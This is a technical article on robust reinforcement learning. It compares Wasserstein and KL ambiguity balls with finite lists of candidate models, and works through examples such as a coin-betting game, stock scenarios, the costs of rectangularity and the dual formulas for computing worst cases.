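# Replacing Wasserstein and KL ambiguity balls by finite sets in robust reinforcement learning, and the error this introduces

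## Robust reinforcement learning and sets of possible models

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial, in the world or in a simulator, how to collect as much reward as it can over time. Much of that learning relies, explicitly or implicitly, on a model of how the environment responds to each action, and the model is usually an estimate. Because the estimate may be wrong, robust reinforcement learning considers a set of candidate models and looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. In much of the literature, this set is a ball, which contains the infinitely many models within a chosen distance of one central estimate. Replacing the ball with a finite list can simplify the computation and make the assumptions easier to inspect, but it introduces an error that must be bounded.

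### States, actions and values

The standard framework is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states s, a set of actions a and, for every state–action pair, a probability distribution P(s,a) over the next state. Together, these distributions form the transition model. "Markov" means that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A move from s to s' under action a yields a reward r(s,a,s'). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may be random and may depend on the past. Its value from a given starting state is the expected sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away weighted by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

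The following example varies one that Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses to teach the subject. There are three states: Start, Good and Bad. From Start the agent picks action a1 or a2 and lands in Good or Bad. Leaving Good pays 1, every other move pays nothing, and both Good and Bad lead straight back to Start. Let a1 reach Good with probability 0.7 and a2 with probability 0.6. For a policy that reaches Good with probability q at each attempt, the values satisfy

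V(Good) = 1 + γ V(Start)

V(Bad) = γ V(Start)

V(Start) = γ [ q V(Good) + (1 − q) V(Bad) ]

and substituting the first two lines into the third gives V(Start) = qγ/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9 the factor γ/(1 − γ²) is 4.74, so always playing a1 is worth 3.32 and always playing a2 is worth 2.84. An agent who trusts the model plays a1.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose the 0.7 was estimated from a few observations and the true probability is 0.4. The policy "always a1" then earns 1.89 instead of 3.32, while a2 would have earned 2.84. The planning calculation can't detect this error because it uses only the estimate. This problem, in which the agent trains under one transition law and acts under another, is called model misspecification.

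The true dynamics can differ from those used in training because data is scarce or because the setting changes. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of moving a pick-and-place policy to a robotic arm with slightly different dynamics, where the same action in the same state leads to a different distribution of next states. Algorithms that don't use an explicit transition model have this problem too. Sester and Decker (2026) point out in *Q-Learning Under Finite Model Uncertainty* that the usual guarantees for such algorithms apply only to the environment that supplied the training transitions.

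The robust approach keeps the estimated nominal model P0 and surrounds it with an ambiguity set, which gives a set 𝒫(s,a) of possible next-state distributions for each state–action pair. The worst-case value of a policy is its smallest expected discounted reward over the ambiguity set, and the learner looks for the policy with the largest worst-case value. In the example, let the probability of reaching Good be either 0.7 or 0.4 for a1, about which the agent knows little, and either 0.6 or 0.55 for a2, about which it knows more. The worst-case values are 1.89 for a1 and 2.61 for a2, so the robust agent switches to a2. If the nominal model is right, the switch lowers the expected discounted reward by 0.47. Whether that loss is justified depends on whether 0.4 was a serious possibility.

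### Rectangular sets and the robust Bellman operator

Researchers often describe robust reinforcement learning as a game in which an adversary picks the transition model from a set of possible models. The worst case also depends on how freely the adversary may combine these models, and the rules for combining them can matter more than the set itself.

In Grand-Clément's original version of the example, a single number p governs both actions, so that a1 reaches Good with probability p and a2 with probability 1 − p. Suppose p is either 0 or 1, and γ is still 0.9. If p never changes, the agent can choose its first action by a fair coin toss, observe which state it reaches, and from then on always take the action that leads to Good. Its expected return is 4.29 under either model, compared with 4.74 for an agent that knows p from the start. If p can change at every visit to Start, earlier observations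 don't help the agent predict later ones, and the best expected return it can guarantee is 2.37, by tossing a coin each time. If the adversary can set the two actions separately, it can make both lead to Bad, which neither original model allows, and the guarantee drops to 0.

In the last arrangement, called (s,a)-rectangularity, the worst case is chosen separately for each state–action pair. (A weaker version, s-rectangularity, separates the choices by state only and covers the case where p ties the two actions together.) Below, "rectangular" alone means (s,a)-rectangular. Sester and Decker also assume (s,a)-rectangularity and let the transition law change from step to step as long as it stays within the set for the current state and action.

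Researchers accept rectangular sets, despite how much pessimism they can add, mostly because general ambiguity sets are so hard to compute with. Grand-Clément shows that for general sets, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. The proof constructs cases where that return depends on whether a network has a round trip through every node, a standard problem with no known efficient algorithm. The best policy may also need to remember the past, as the coin-tossing agent did. A rectangular set removes both difficulties and reduces the infinite-horizon problem to a one-step problem that the learner solves repeatedly.

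The one-step problem is the robust Bellman operator T. It takes any guess V of the values and returns a new one:

(TV)(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s,a) of E_P[ r(s,a,s') + γ V(s') ]

For each action, the operator T finds the worst expectation over the set of models, and it then takes the highest of these values. Sester and Decker show that, for finite sets, the optimal worst-case value function solves V = TV. Any policy that picks a maximising action in every state is then optimal.

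The operator is a γ-contraction. For any two guesses U and V,

‖TU − TV‖ ≤ γ ‖U − V‖

where ‖·‖ is the largest absolute difference over states. The reason is short. If U and V differ by at most c in every state, then under any fixed P the two expectations differ by at most γc, and neither the minimum over P nor the maximum over actions can widen a gap that holds for every P and every action. It follows that V = TV has exactly one solution and that repeated application of T, starting anywhere, closes in on it; after t rounds the error is at most γ^t times the initial one. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds are enough to cut the error by a factor of 100. In the example, starting from zero, the value of Start runs through 0, 0.495, 0.495 and 0.896 on its way to 2.61. The same inequality later limits how one-step errors build up.

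None of this depends on the form of 𝒫(s,a), provided the minimum exists. The set may be a ball or a list of three distributions, and this choice affects the computation needed to find the minimum.

### Two distances between distributions

A ball needs a notion of distance, and two dominate the field.

The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a pile of mass and asks how much work it takes to reshape one pile into another. It presupposes a distance d(x,y) between states. A transport plan Γ lists how much mass Γ(x,y) goes from each x to each y, so that the amounts leaving x add up to P0(x) and the amounts arriving at y add up to P(y). For an order q of at least 1,

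W_q(P, P0) = ( min over plans Γ of the sum of Γ(x,y) · d(x,y)^q )^(1/q)

With q = 1 this is simply mass times distance under the cheapest plan. Larger q penalises long hauls more heavily.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares probabilities outcome by outcome and pays no attention to where the outcomes lie:

D(P‖P0) = sum over x of P(x) · ln( P(x) / P0(x) )

Outcomes with P(x) = 0 contribute nothing. If P gives positive probability to an outcome that P0 rules out, the divergence is infinite.

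Take three possible next states at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line; they might be stock levels in a small shop. Let P0 = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and P = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). One way to turn P0 into P is to shift 0.2 of the mass from position 1 to position 0, and 0.1 from position 2 to position 1. Every shift covers one unit, so the cost is 0.3. No plan can do better, because the average position falls from 1.1 to 0.8, and moving an amount m over a distance d changes the average by at most m·d. Hence W_1 = 0.3. For q = 2 the same plan is still the cheapest and gives W_2 = √0.3, about 0.55. The KL divergence is

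0.4 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln(2/3) = 0.277 − 0.089 − 0.081 = 0.107

Swapping the arguments gives 0.095, so KL is not symmetric and the order must be stated. A Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every P with W_q(P, P0) ≤ ε, and a KL ball of radius ρ contains every P with D(P‖P0) ≤ ρ. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) defines its ambiguity sets this way for general q and also requires the reference law to have a finite q-th moment, which matters only when the state space is unbounded.

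### What each ball lets in

A few more pairs show that the two distances disagree about more than scale.

| Positions | P0 | P | W_1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.300 | 0.107 |
| 0, 1, 2 | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | (0, 0.625, 0.375) | 0.275 | 0.223 |
| 0, 1, 10 | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 1.100 | 0.107 |
| 0, 1, 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.100 | infinite |

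The Wasserstein distance and the KL divergence rank the first two alternatives in opposite orders. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.28 around P0 contains the second alternative but not the first, while a KL ball of radius 0.15 contains the first but not the second. Moving the last state from position 2 to position 10, as in the third row, almost quadruples the Wasserstein distance but leaves the KL divergence unchanged.

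The fourth row shows a qualitative difference between the two balls. A KL ball contains only distributions that reweight outcomes the nominal model already allows. They can lower an outcome's probability, even to zero, but no radius, however large, adds a new outcome. A Wasserstein ball can include distributions that put mass on any state, though moving mass uses up the radius in proportion to the distance it travels. In the simplest example, from Zhu and colleagues, two distributions each put all their mass on a single point. W_1 is then the distance between the points, while the KL divergence is infinite whenever the points differ.

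Which behaviour is preferable depends on what a zero in the nominal model means. Sometimes it marks an event that is truly impossible, such as an illegal move in a board game. The KL ball then correctly excludes that event, while an unrestricted Wasserstein ball leads the agent to guard against it needlessly. Often, though, a zero only means that the event did not occur in the data. If some next state has a true probability of 1 per cent, 50 observations will miss it about 60 per cent of the time, and the KL ball around the observed frequencies then excludes the true distribution at every radius. The Wasserstein ball has a different weakness, which is that someone must choose the distance d between states. A poor choice places harmless models far from the nominal model and dangerous ones close to it, or the reverse.

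### Why learners use balls

One attraction of an ambiguity ball is that a single number, its radius, sets how cautious the policy is. Sester and Decker illustrate this with a coin game. A player sees how many of ten coins landed heads, then bets that the next throw will show more heads, bets that it will show fewer, or sits out. A bet wins one dollar if it is correct and loses one dollar otherwise, including on a tie. Under the nominal model of fair coins, the best policy bets in ten of the eleven states, all but five heads. With a Wasserstein ball of radius 1 around the fair-coin distribution, the robust policy bets only at 0, 1, 9 and 10 heads. At radius 2 it never bets. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the radius with the agent's epistemic uncertainty, the part of its uncertainty that comes from not knowing the environment, and treats the KL and Wasserstein versions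 as two forms of the same idea.

The centre P0 can be the observed frequencies of next states, and statistical results can relate the radius to the number of observations. *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (2026), for example, uses a W_1 ball around an empirical distribution as its ambiguity set. If there is a simulator but no data, the centre can come from the simulator.

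The remaining reason is computational. For both kinds of ball, convex duality turns a minimum over infinitely many distributions into a much smaller problem. In practice, people still use approximations. For example, the dispatch framework derives the exact dual form of its worst case but then runs a penalised version based on samples.

### Early work, and the question of a list

Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs to 1973 and dates the field's active period from the mid-2000s. The usual starting points are two 2005 papers, Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. According to Sester and Decker, the second already includes uncertainty given by finitely many scenarios, so finite sets of models date back to the start of modern robust dynamic programming. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem's *Robust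 Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proved that for general, non-rectangular sets, the optimal policy may have to depend on history.

With a list, the inner minimum of the Bellman operator needs no duality, because the learner computes one expectation per listed model and keeps the smallest. But the list may omit the worst model in the ball. In the earlier example, P0 = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) at positions 0, 1 and 2, and the W_1 ball around it has radius 0.3. A list of two models, P0 itself and P = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), can replace this ball. If the values of the three next states are 0, 1 and 2, the worst expectation over the ball is 0.8, and P attains it, so the list gives the same answer. If the values are instead 2, 1 and 0, the worst expectation over the ball is 0.6, attained for instance at (0, 0.6, 0.4). The list then returns the nominal value of 0.9 and gives no protection, because P now has a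 higher expectation than P0. The error therefore depends on the value function, which the learner does not know until it has solved the problem.

A finite set that replaces a ball must therefore approximate it closely for every value function that planning might produce, and the remaining error must stay tolerable after the learner repeats the step over the whole horizon. A simpler question to settle first is whether the ball was the right set.

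## Choosing between a ball and a list of models

A ball suits a planner who has one model and expects it to be slightly wrong in ways nobody can specify, while a list suits a planner who has several models and no good reason to trust one over the others. Sester and Decker mention models from different estimation methods, stress scenarios, market regimes and expert judgements. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe an inventory problem in which customer demand may follow a low, normal or peak season. In *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, Steimle, Kaufman and Denton plan blood pressure and cholesterol treatment when published models of cardiovascular risk conflict.

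In these cases the candidates can lie far apart, and none of them is an obvious centre. A planner who uses a ball must pick one as the nominal model and widen the radius until the ball reaches the rest. The ball then also contains every other distribution within that radius, including many that came from no estimate or expert. A list leaves these out, and it can also combine distributions of different types, such as a binomial distribution and a set of observed frequencies.

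The drawback of a list is that it has no radius to tie to the amount of data, and planners have no statistical result for determining whether a scenario is missing. Sester and Decker state that their guarantees concern the specified set and do not establish that it contains the true law. The same caveat applies to a ball with a hand-picked radius.

### A list also covers its mixtures

A list may look as if it protects only against a few isolated distributions, but it covers all their mixtures too. Let P_1, …, P_N be the candidates for one state–action pair, and let P be a mixture that gives them weights w_1, …, w_N, which are non-negative and add up to 1. For any function g of the next state,

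E_P[g] = w_1 E_{P_1}[g] + … + w_N E_{P_N}[g] ≥ min over k of E_{P_k}[g]

because a weighted average is never below its smallest term. Each P_k is itself a mixture, with all the weight on one candidate, so the minimum over all mixtures equals the minimum over the list.

The set of all mixtures is the convex hull of the list. Applying the result with g(s') = r(s,a,s') + γV(s') shows that the robust Bellman operator is the same for the list and its convex hull, and therefore so are the worst-case values and optimal policies. The gaps between the list's members thus do not make it less pessimistic than its convex hull.

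Mixing two distributions is different from averaging their parameters, though. Let Bin(10, p) be the distribution of the number of heads when ten coins each land heads with probability p. An equal mixture of Bin(10, 0.5) and Bin(10, 0.6) has mean 5.5 and variance 2.70. Bin(10, 0.55) has the same mean, but its variance is 2.475. No other mixture of the two has mean 5.5, so Bin(10, 0.55) lies outside their convex hull. A planner who believes p could be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.6 therefore can't assume that listing the two endpoints is enough.

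### The coin game with lists and with balls

Sester and Decker compare lists with balls in their coin game, where the player bets that the next throw of ten coins will show more or fewer heads than the last, or sits out. The first list is {Bin(10, 0.5), Bin(10, 0.6)} and the second is {Bin(10, 0.5), Bin(10, 0.3)}. Each list is the same for every state and action. For each one, they include the smallest W_1 ball around Bin(10, 0.5) that contains it. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 moves mass only upwards and raises the mean by one head, so the first ball has radius 1. Lowering p to 0.3 moves mass only downwards and lowers the mean by two heads, so the second has radius 2.

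| Planned against | Bets on more heads at | Sits out at | Bets on fewer heads at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins only | 0–4 | 5 | 6–10 |
| List 0.5, 0.6 | 0–4 | 5, 6 | 7–10 |
| Ball of radius 1 | 0, 1 | 2–8 | 9, 10 |
| List 0.5, 0.3 | 0–2 | 3–5 | 6–10 |
| Ball of radius 2 | never | 0–10 | never |

With the first list, the robust policy differs from the fair-coin policy in only one state. At six heads, a bet on fewer heads wins with probability 0.62 if the coins are fair but only 0.37 if p = 0.6, so the robust player does not make that bet. All the other bets have a positive expected payoff under both candidates.

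The ball of radius 1 removes five more bets. One of them is the bet on more than two heads, which wins with probability 0.945 under fair coins. The adversary may move probability mass as long as the total of mass times distance stays within 1. To make the player lose as often as possible, it moves all the mass on three and four heads, and part of the mass on five, down to two. The bet then wins with probability 0.465, and its expected payoff is −0.07. Under this distribution, exactly two heads come up 52 per cent of the time, whereas ten independent coins with a common p never give two heads more than about 30 per cent of the time.

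To test the policies, Sester and Decker fix a true value of p and compute the long-run average reward per throw directly from the binomial probabilities, so the results contain no simulation noise.

| Planned against | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins only | −0.185 | −0.010 | 0.231 | 0.354 | 0.231 | −0.185 |
| List 0.5, 0.6 | −0.191 | −0.043 | 0.157 | 0.304 | 0.298 | −0.103 |
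| Ball of radius 1 | 0.151 | 0.112 | 0.044 | 0.021 | 0.044 | 0.151 |
| List 0.5, 0.3 | 0.050 | 0.210 | 0.247 | 0.227 | 0.119 | −0.191 |
| Ball of radius 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.6, the policy for the first list earns 0.298 per throw and the policy for its ball earns 0.044. If the coins are fair, the list policy earns 0.05 less per throw than the fair-coin policy, and the ball policy earns 0.33 less. At p = 0.2, the ball policy does better, earning 0.151 per throw compared with −0.191 for the list policy. Throws then mostly show one to three heads. At two and three heads, the list policy still bets on more heads and usually loses, while the ball policy places no bet.

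This reversal is weaker evidence for the ball than it looks. Bin(10, 0.2) is at distance 3 from the fair-coin distribution, so it lies outside both the ball of radius 1 and the list, and neither policy has a guarantee there. At p = 0.1, which is even further out, the ball policy loses 0.077 per throw. At p = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which are inside the ball, the list policy earns more. Within its radius, the ball adds only protection against distributions that no set of identical, independent coins can produce. That protection is useless if the player knows that these are ordinary coins, but it could matter a great deal if someone may be manipulating the throws.

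Sester and Decker conclude only that the choice of set affects the policy and its performance, and that no set is best in every case. Their two lists are alternatives to the balls and would be very poor approximations of them. When the current state is two heads and the bet is on more heads, the worst expected payoff is 0.89 over the first list and −0.07 over its ball, in a game where payoffs range from −1 to 1. A list meant to approximate the ball would have to include a distribution close to the one that puts 52 per cent of its mass on two heads.

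### A list of market scenarios

The same paper also tests a list on real data, the daily returns of seven large US stocks, including Nvidia, Apple and JP Morgan. It uses only the sign of each return. The agent sees the last five signs and its own current position, and it can buy, sell short or stay out. It earns 1 when its position is on the right side of the market and loses 1 when it is on the wrong side, with a charge of 0.1 for each unit of change in position. The list for each stock has four models. One comes from the whole training period, 2010 to 2021. The others come from three 250-day stretches within it: those with the most sign changes, the largest surplus of rises and the largest surplus of falls.

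Over three test periods between 2022 and 2025, the robust policy averaged −0.0048, −0.0035 and −0.0024 per day. In the first period, when buying and holding lost 0.030 per day, this was a smaller loss than any of the four single-model policies made. In the later two periods, buying and holding earned 0.088 and 0.101, and the robust policy missed nearly all of that gain. An agent that never traded would have scored exactly 0 and beaten the robust policy in all three periods. (The score counts correct directions and says nothing about money earned.)

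Staying out yields 0 under every model, so an exactly optimal robust policy that starts without a position has a worst-case value of at least 0 over the list. The small losses must therefore come from market behaviour outside the list, from chance or from imperfect learning. They are about as large as the variation between training runs, and the experiment can't separate these causes. It does show that a carefully chosen list of historical stress periods can lead to a policy almost indistinguishable from doing nothing.

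### Lists per pair and lists of whole models

Any list of scenarios raises the question of whether the adversary must keep to one of them. Each of the four stock models gives a next-state distribution for every state–action pair. Sester and Decker apply the list to each pair separately, so the adversary may take the distribution for one pair from the rising market and for the next pair from the falling one. It may also choose again at every step. After the same five days, the agent must therefore allow for a falling market if it buys and a rising market if it sells short.

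The number of whole models grows exponentially with the number of state–action pairs. The example with Start, Good and Bad has three states and two actions, so it has six pairs. With four candidates for each pair, the adversary can assemble 4^6 = 4,096 whole models. The rectangular update finds the minimum for each pair separately, so it computes only 6 × 4 = 24 expectations and doesn't need to enumerate the models. The stock problem has 96 states and three actions, or 288 pairs. The adversary can then assemble up to 4^288 whole models, a number with 174 digits, but one round of updates computes only 1,152 expectations.

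Often, however, the planner assumes that one model on the list holds for the entire run, and wants protection against each of them. For example, a patient's disease follows one course, even if doctors disagree about which model describes it. Such a set with a worst-case objective is a multi-environment MDP. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) specifies that one environment is selected before execution and remains fixed. The multi-model MDPs of Steimle and colleagues use the same kind of list but maximise a weighted average of the returns instead of the smallest one.

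### Why a fixed whole model is hard to plan against

Evaluating a given policy against such a list is easy, because the planner only has to compute the policy's value under each model, as in an ordinary MDP, and take the smallest. Finding the best policy is computationally hard even with two models, as Li (2025) shows in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

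In this construction, the agent goes through n rounds, and round t has a weight w_t. In each round it picks action 0 or action 1. Under the first model, action 0 incurs a penalty of w_t and action 1 incurs none. Under the second model, the penalties are swapped. If the agent must fix all its actions in advance, its total penalty under the first model is the sum of the weights of the rounds where it picks action 0, and its total under the second is the sum of the remaining weights. The worst case is the larger total, so the best plan splits the weights into two groups whose sums are as equal as possible.

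With weights 5, 4, 3 and 2, the agent can put 5 and 2 in one group and 4 and 3 in the other, for a worst-case cost of 7. Deciding whether a set of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is the partition problem. It is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it when the numbers can be large. A fast method for planning against two fixed models would also solve the partition problem efficiently.

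The example also shows why the Bellman approach fails. Whether action 0 is a good choice in round 3 depends on how much loss the agent has already accepted under each model in the other rounds, and the current state does not contain this information. In a rectangular problem the agent would not need it, since the adversary's choice in round 3 would not restrict the adversary's choices in other rounds.

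Letting the agent randomise or remember doesn't remove the difficulty in general. In the original construction, an agent that tosses a fair coin in every round has an expected cost of 7 under both models without solving any partition problem. But Li adds a second decision to each round, chosen so that any randomisation raises the sum of the two costs. Finding the best randomised policy that depends only on the state and the time is then also NP-hard. Li also gives a small problem with two models in which a policy with worst-case cost 0 is better than every nearby policy, although the best policy has a worst-case cost of −1. Gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps and reach the optimum when there is a single model, can get stuck there.

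An agent with memory does better in the example, because the first round reveals which model holds. If it meets the weight 5 first, it incurs a cost of at most 5 in that round and none afterwards. In most problems, the evidence arrives slowly and depends on the agent's own actions. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) handles this by adding the environment's identity to the state as a hidden component. This makes the problem partially observable, so a good plan must specify an action for every possible history, and the number of histories can grow exponentially with the horizon.

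For a list of whole MDPs and a finite horizon, the problem is PSPACE-complete if policies may use the history, as *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) recounts. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most researchers believe that it is larger. For policies that use only the current state and the time, the paper proves that the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which lies between NP and PSPACE in difficulty.

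With a fixed model, the problem is still hard when the average replaces the worst case. Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021), in *Policy Based Branch and Bound*, report that the weighted multi-model problem is NP-hard for both finite and infinite horizons. According to *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022), maximising the average reward over a set of MDPs is NP-complete for horizons of three steps or more, and even guaranteeing more than 7/8 of the optimum is NP-hard.

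These problems are hard because the model stays fixed. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the multi-model problem becomes easy if a new model is drawn independently at every step. Past observations then carry no information about the next model, and the agent faces an ordinary MDP with averaged probabilities.

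A compromise between a fixed model and a fully free adversary can still be computationally hard. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) lets the adversary deviate from the nominal model in a limited number of states. It proves that the problem is still NP-hard when the adversary commits in advance, even if the set for each state is a line segment between two points.

### What rectangular treatment costs

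A planner with a list of whole models can avoid the computational hardness by treating it as a separate list for each state-action pair. The resulting rectangular set contains every model on the original list, so the worst-case value computed over it may be lower than the worst case over the original list, but never higher.

The rectangular guarantee can be far too low. In the partition example, the adversary would make the agent pay in every round, for a total of 14 instead of 7. In Grand-Clément's example with p equal to 0 or 1, the guarantee fell from 4.29 to 0. The gap is less extreme in the coin game when p is either 0.5 or 0.6 and never changes. The player sees every throw, whether or not it bets, so it can eventually tell which value is right and switch to the best policy for that value. That policy earns 0.354 per throw at p = 0.5 and 0.351 at p = 0.6. The rectangular policy earns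 0.304 and 0.298, about 0.05 less per throw, because it plans as if the coins could be swapped at any time.

Li, Hu and colleagues describe a less cautious way to build a rectangular set from whole models. In each state, the adversary chooses mixture weights for the models and must use the same weights for every action. If all weights are allowed, this gives the smallest convex s-rectangular set that contains the listed models. Letting the weights differ between actions gives the smallest convex (s,a)-rectangular set that contains them, which is larger. In Grand-Clément's example, the guaranteed value is 2.37 with the smaller set and 0 with the larger one.

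The planner can also recover some of the lost precision after computing a policy from the rectangular set. Evaluating a fixed policy is easy, so the planner can calculate the policy's value under each whole model. The smallest of these values is a valid guarantee if one of the models holds throughout, and it is at least as high as the guarantee from the rectangular set. The policy itself may still be more cautious than necessary.

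The rectangular reading is sometimes right because the dynamics can change over time, as when wind changes from minute to minute or a market moves from one regime to another. It also makes sense when the estimates for different state–action pairs come from separate data, since there is then no reason to expect their errors to be related. The Wasserstein and KL balls around P0(s,a) are already rectangular, with a separate ball for each pair. Replacing them with finite sets therefore gives a separate list for each pair, and the hardness of planning against a fixed whole model does not arise.

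## Solving a ball exactly, without a list

For both Wasserstein and KL balls, computing the inner minimum of the robust Bellman operator usually reduces to a search over a single number. The alternative to a list is therefore an exact method that is already fast.

For a fixed state–action pair (s,a), let g(y) = r(s,a,y) + γV(y) be the reward plus the discounted value of landing in state y. The task is to find the smallest E_P[g] over all P in the ball around P0. Suppose there are three possible next states, at positions 0, 1 and 2, with P0 = (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) and g = (0, 3, 4). The nominal mean of g is 2.5, and position 0 is the worst outcome.

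### The worst case over a Wasserstein ball

Choosing a distribution in the Wasserstein ball amounts to choosing a transport plan Γ that starts from P0 and has a total cost of at most ε^q. Suppose the adversary pays a price λ ≥ 0 for each unit of transport cost. For every plan within the budget,

sum of Γ(x,y) g(y) ≥ sum of Γ(x,y) [ g(y) + λ d(x,y)^q ] − λε^q

≥ E_{x∼P0}[ min over y of ( g(y) + λ d(x,y)^q ) ] − λε^q

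The first inequality holds because the plan costs at most ε^q. The second holds because no plan can do better than send all the mass at each x to the destination with the lowest sum of g and transport price. Every λ thus gives a lower bound on the worst case, and the highest of these bounds is the worst case itself:

min over the ball of E_P[g] = sup over λ ≥ 0 of { E_{x∼P0}[ min over y of ( g(y) + λ d(x,y)^q ) ] − λε^q }

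This equality is an instance of linear programming duality when there are finitely many states. For continuous functions on a compact state space, *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* takes it from a 2019 theorem by Blanchet and Murthy.

Moving mass from x to y is worthwhile only if it lowers g by at least λ per unit of transport cost. The adversary therefore makes the moves that lower g most per unit of transport cost, and stops when the budget runs out.

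In the example, take q = 1 and ε = 0.2. Moving mass from position 1 to position 0 lowers g by 3 over a distance of 1. Moving it from 2 to 0 lowers g by 4 over a distance of 2, or 2 per unit, and moving it from 2 to 1 lowers g by 1 over a distance of 1. The first move lowers g the most per unit of distance, so the adversary uses the whole budget on it and moves a mass of 0.2. The worst distribution is (0.45, 0.30, 0.25), and its mean is 2.5 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.9.

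The dual formula gives the same answer. The expression in braces equals 0.8λ for λ up to 2, 1 + 0.3λ between 2 and 3, and 2.5 − 0.2λ above 3, so its maximum is 1.9, at λ = 3. On each piece, the slope is the transport cost the adversary would choose at that λ, minus the budget of 0.2. Below λ = 2, the adversary would move all the mass to position 0, for a transport cost of 1.0. Between 2 and 3, it would move only the mass at position 1, for a transport cost of 0.5, and above 3 it would move nothing. At λ = 3, moving the mass at position 1 and leaving it in place are equally good for the adversary, so it can move just enough to use up the budget.

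The same reasoning gives the answer for any radius. The worst mean falls by 3 per unit of radius until ε = 0.5, when position 1 is empty, and then by 2 per unit until ε = 1, when all the mass is at position 0. The worst mean also depends on the order q. With q = 2 and the same radius of 0.2, the budget is 0.2² = 0.04, so the adversary moves 0.04 of the mass and the worst mean is 2.38.

### The worst case over a KL ball

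For the KL ball, the adversary reweights the outcomes instead of moving mass. For β > 0, define

P_β(y) = P0(y) exp(−g(y)/β) / Z_β, where Z_β = E_{P0}[ exp(−g/β) ]

Compared with P0, this distribution gives more weight to outcomes with a low g and less to those with a high g, and the shift is stronger for small β. Taking the logarithm of P_β/P0 and averaging under any P with finite divergence from P0 gives

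E_P[g] = −β ln Z_β − β D(P‖P0) + β D(P‖P_β)

For P in the ball, D(P‖P0) is at most ρ, and the last term is never negative. Hence E_P[g] ≥ −β ln Z_β − βρ, with equality if P is P_β itself and P_β lies exactly on the boundary of the ball. It follows that

min over the ball of E_P[g] = sup over β > 0 of { −β ln E_{P0}[ exp(−g/β) ] − βρ }

and the worst distribution is P_β at the best β. The derivative of the expression in braces with respect to β is D(P_β‖P0) − ρ. To find the maximum, a solver raises β when P_β lies outside the ball and lowers it when P_β lies inside.

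With ρ = 0.05, the best β in the example is about 5.08. The worst distribution is about (0.390, 0.432, 0.178), with a mean of 2.007.

The boundary argument fails for large radii, because D(P_β‖P0) never exceeds −ln 0.25 = 1.386, the divergence of the distribution that puts all probability on position 0. Once ρ reaches that level, the ball contains this distribution and the worst mean is 0, which the formula approaches as β goes to 0. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for whole decision problems in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*. When the radius is at least ln(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive probability in the nominal model, the robust problem becomes a worst-path problem, which depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are.

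The two worst distributions in the example differ in shape.

| Distribution | Probabilities | Mean of g | W_1 from P0 | KL divergence from P0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) | 2.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst in the W_1 ball, ε = 0.2 | (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) | 1.900 | 0.200 | 0.111 |
| Worst in the KL ball, ρ = 0.05 | (0.390, 0.432, 0.178) | 2.007 | 0.213 | 0.050 |

Each worst-case distribution lies outside the other ball. The Wasserstein adversary leaves the probability of the best outcome at 0.25, because moving mass from there uses the budget inefficiently. The KL adversary lowers that probability by a larger factor than any other, because its reweighting depends only on g, not on the distance to position 0.

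### What the search costs

Both dual expressions are concave functions of one number, so bisection can find the maximum once the search has an upper limit. *Policy Gradient Learning* derives a limit for λ by comparing values of the dual expression. At λ = 0 it is at least the smallest value of g, and at any other λ it is at most the nominal mean minus λε^q. A λ therefore cannot be best if λε^q is greater than the nominal mean minus the smallest value of g. In the example, this rules out every λ above 2.5/0.2 = 12.5. The same argument limits β to 2.5/0.05 = 50. Twenty halvings shrink an interval of length 50 to less than 0.0001.

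With n possible next states, each step of the KL search computes n exponentials. A step of the Wasserstein search makes up to n² comparisons, because it finds the best destination for each starting position. A list of N models takes N·n multiplications. So if the nominal distribution is known and the state space is small, a list of several dozen models per pair is no faster than the exact KL search and is less accurate.

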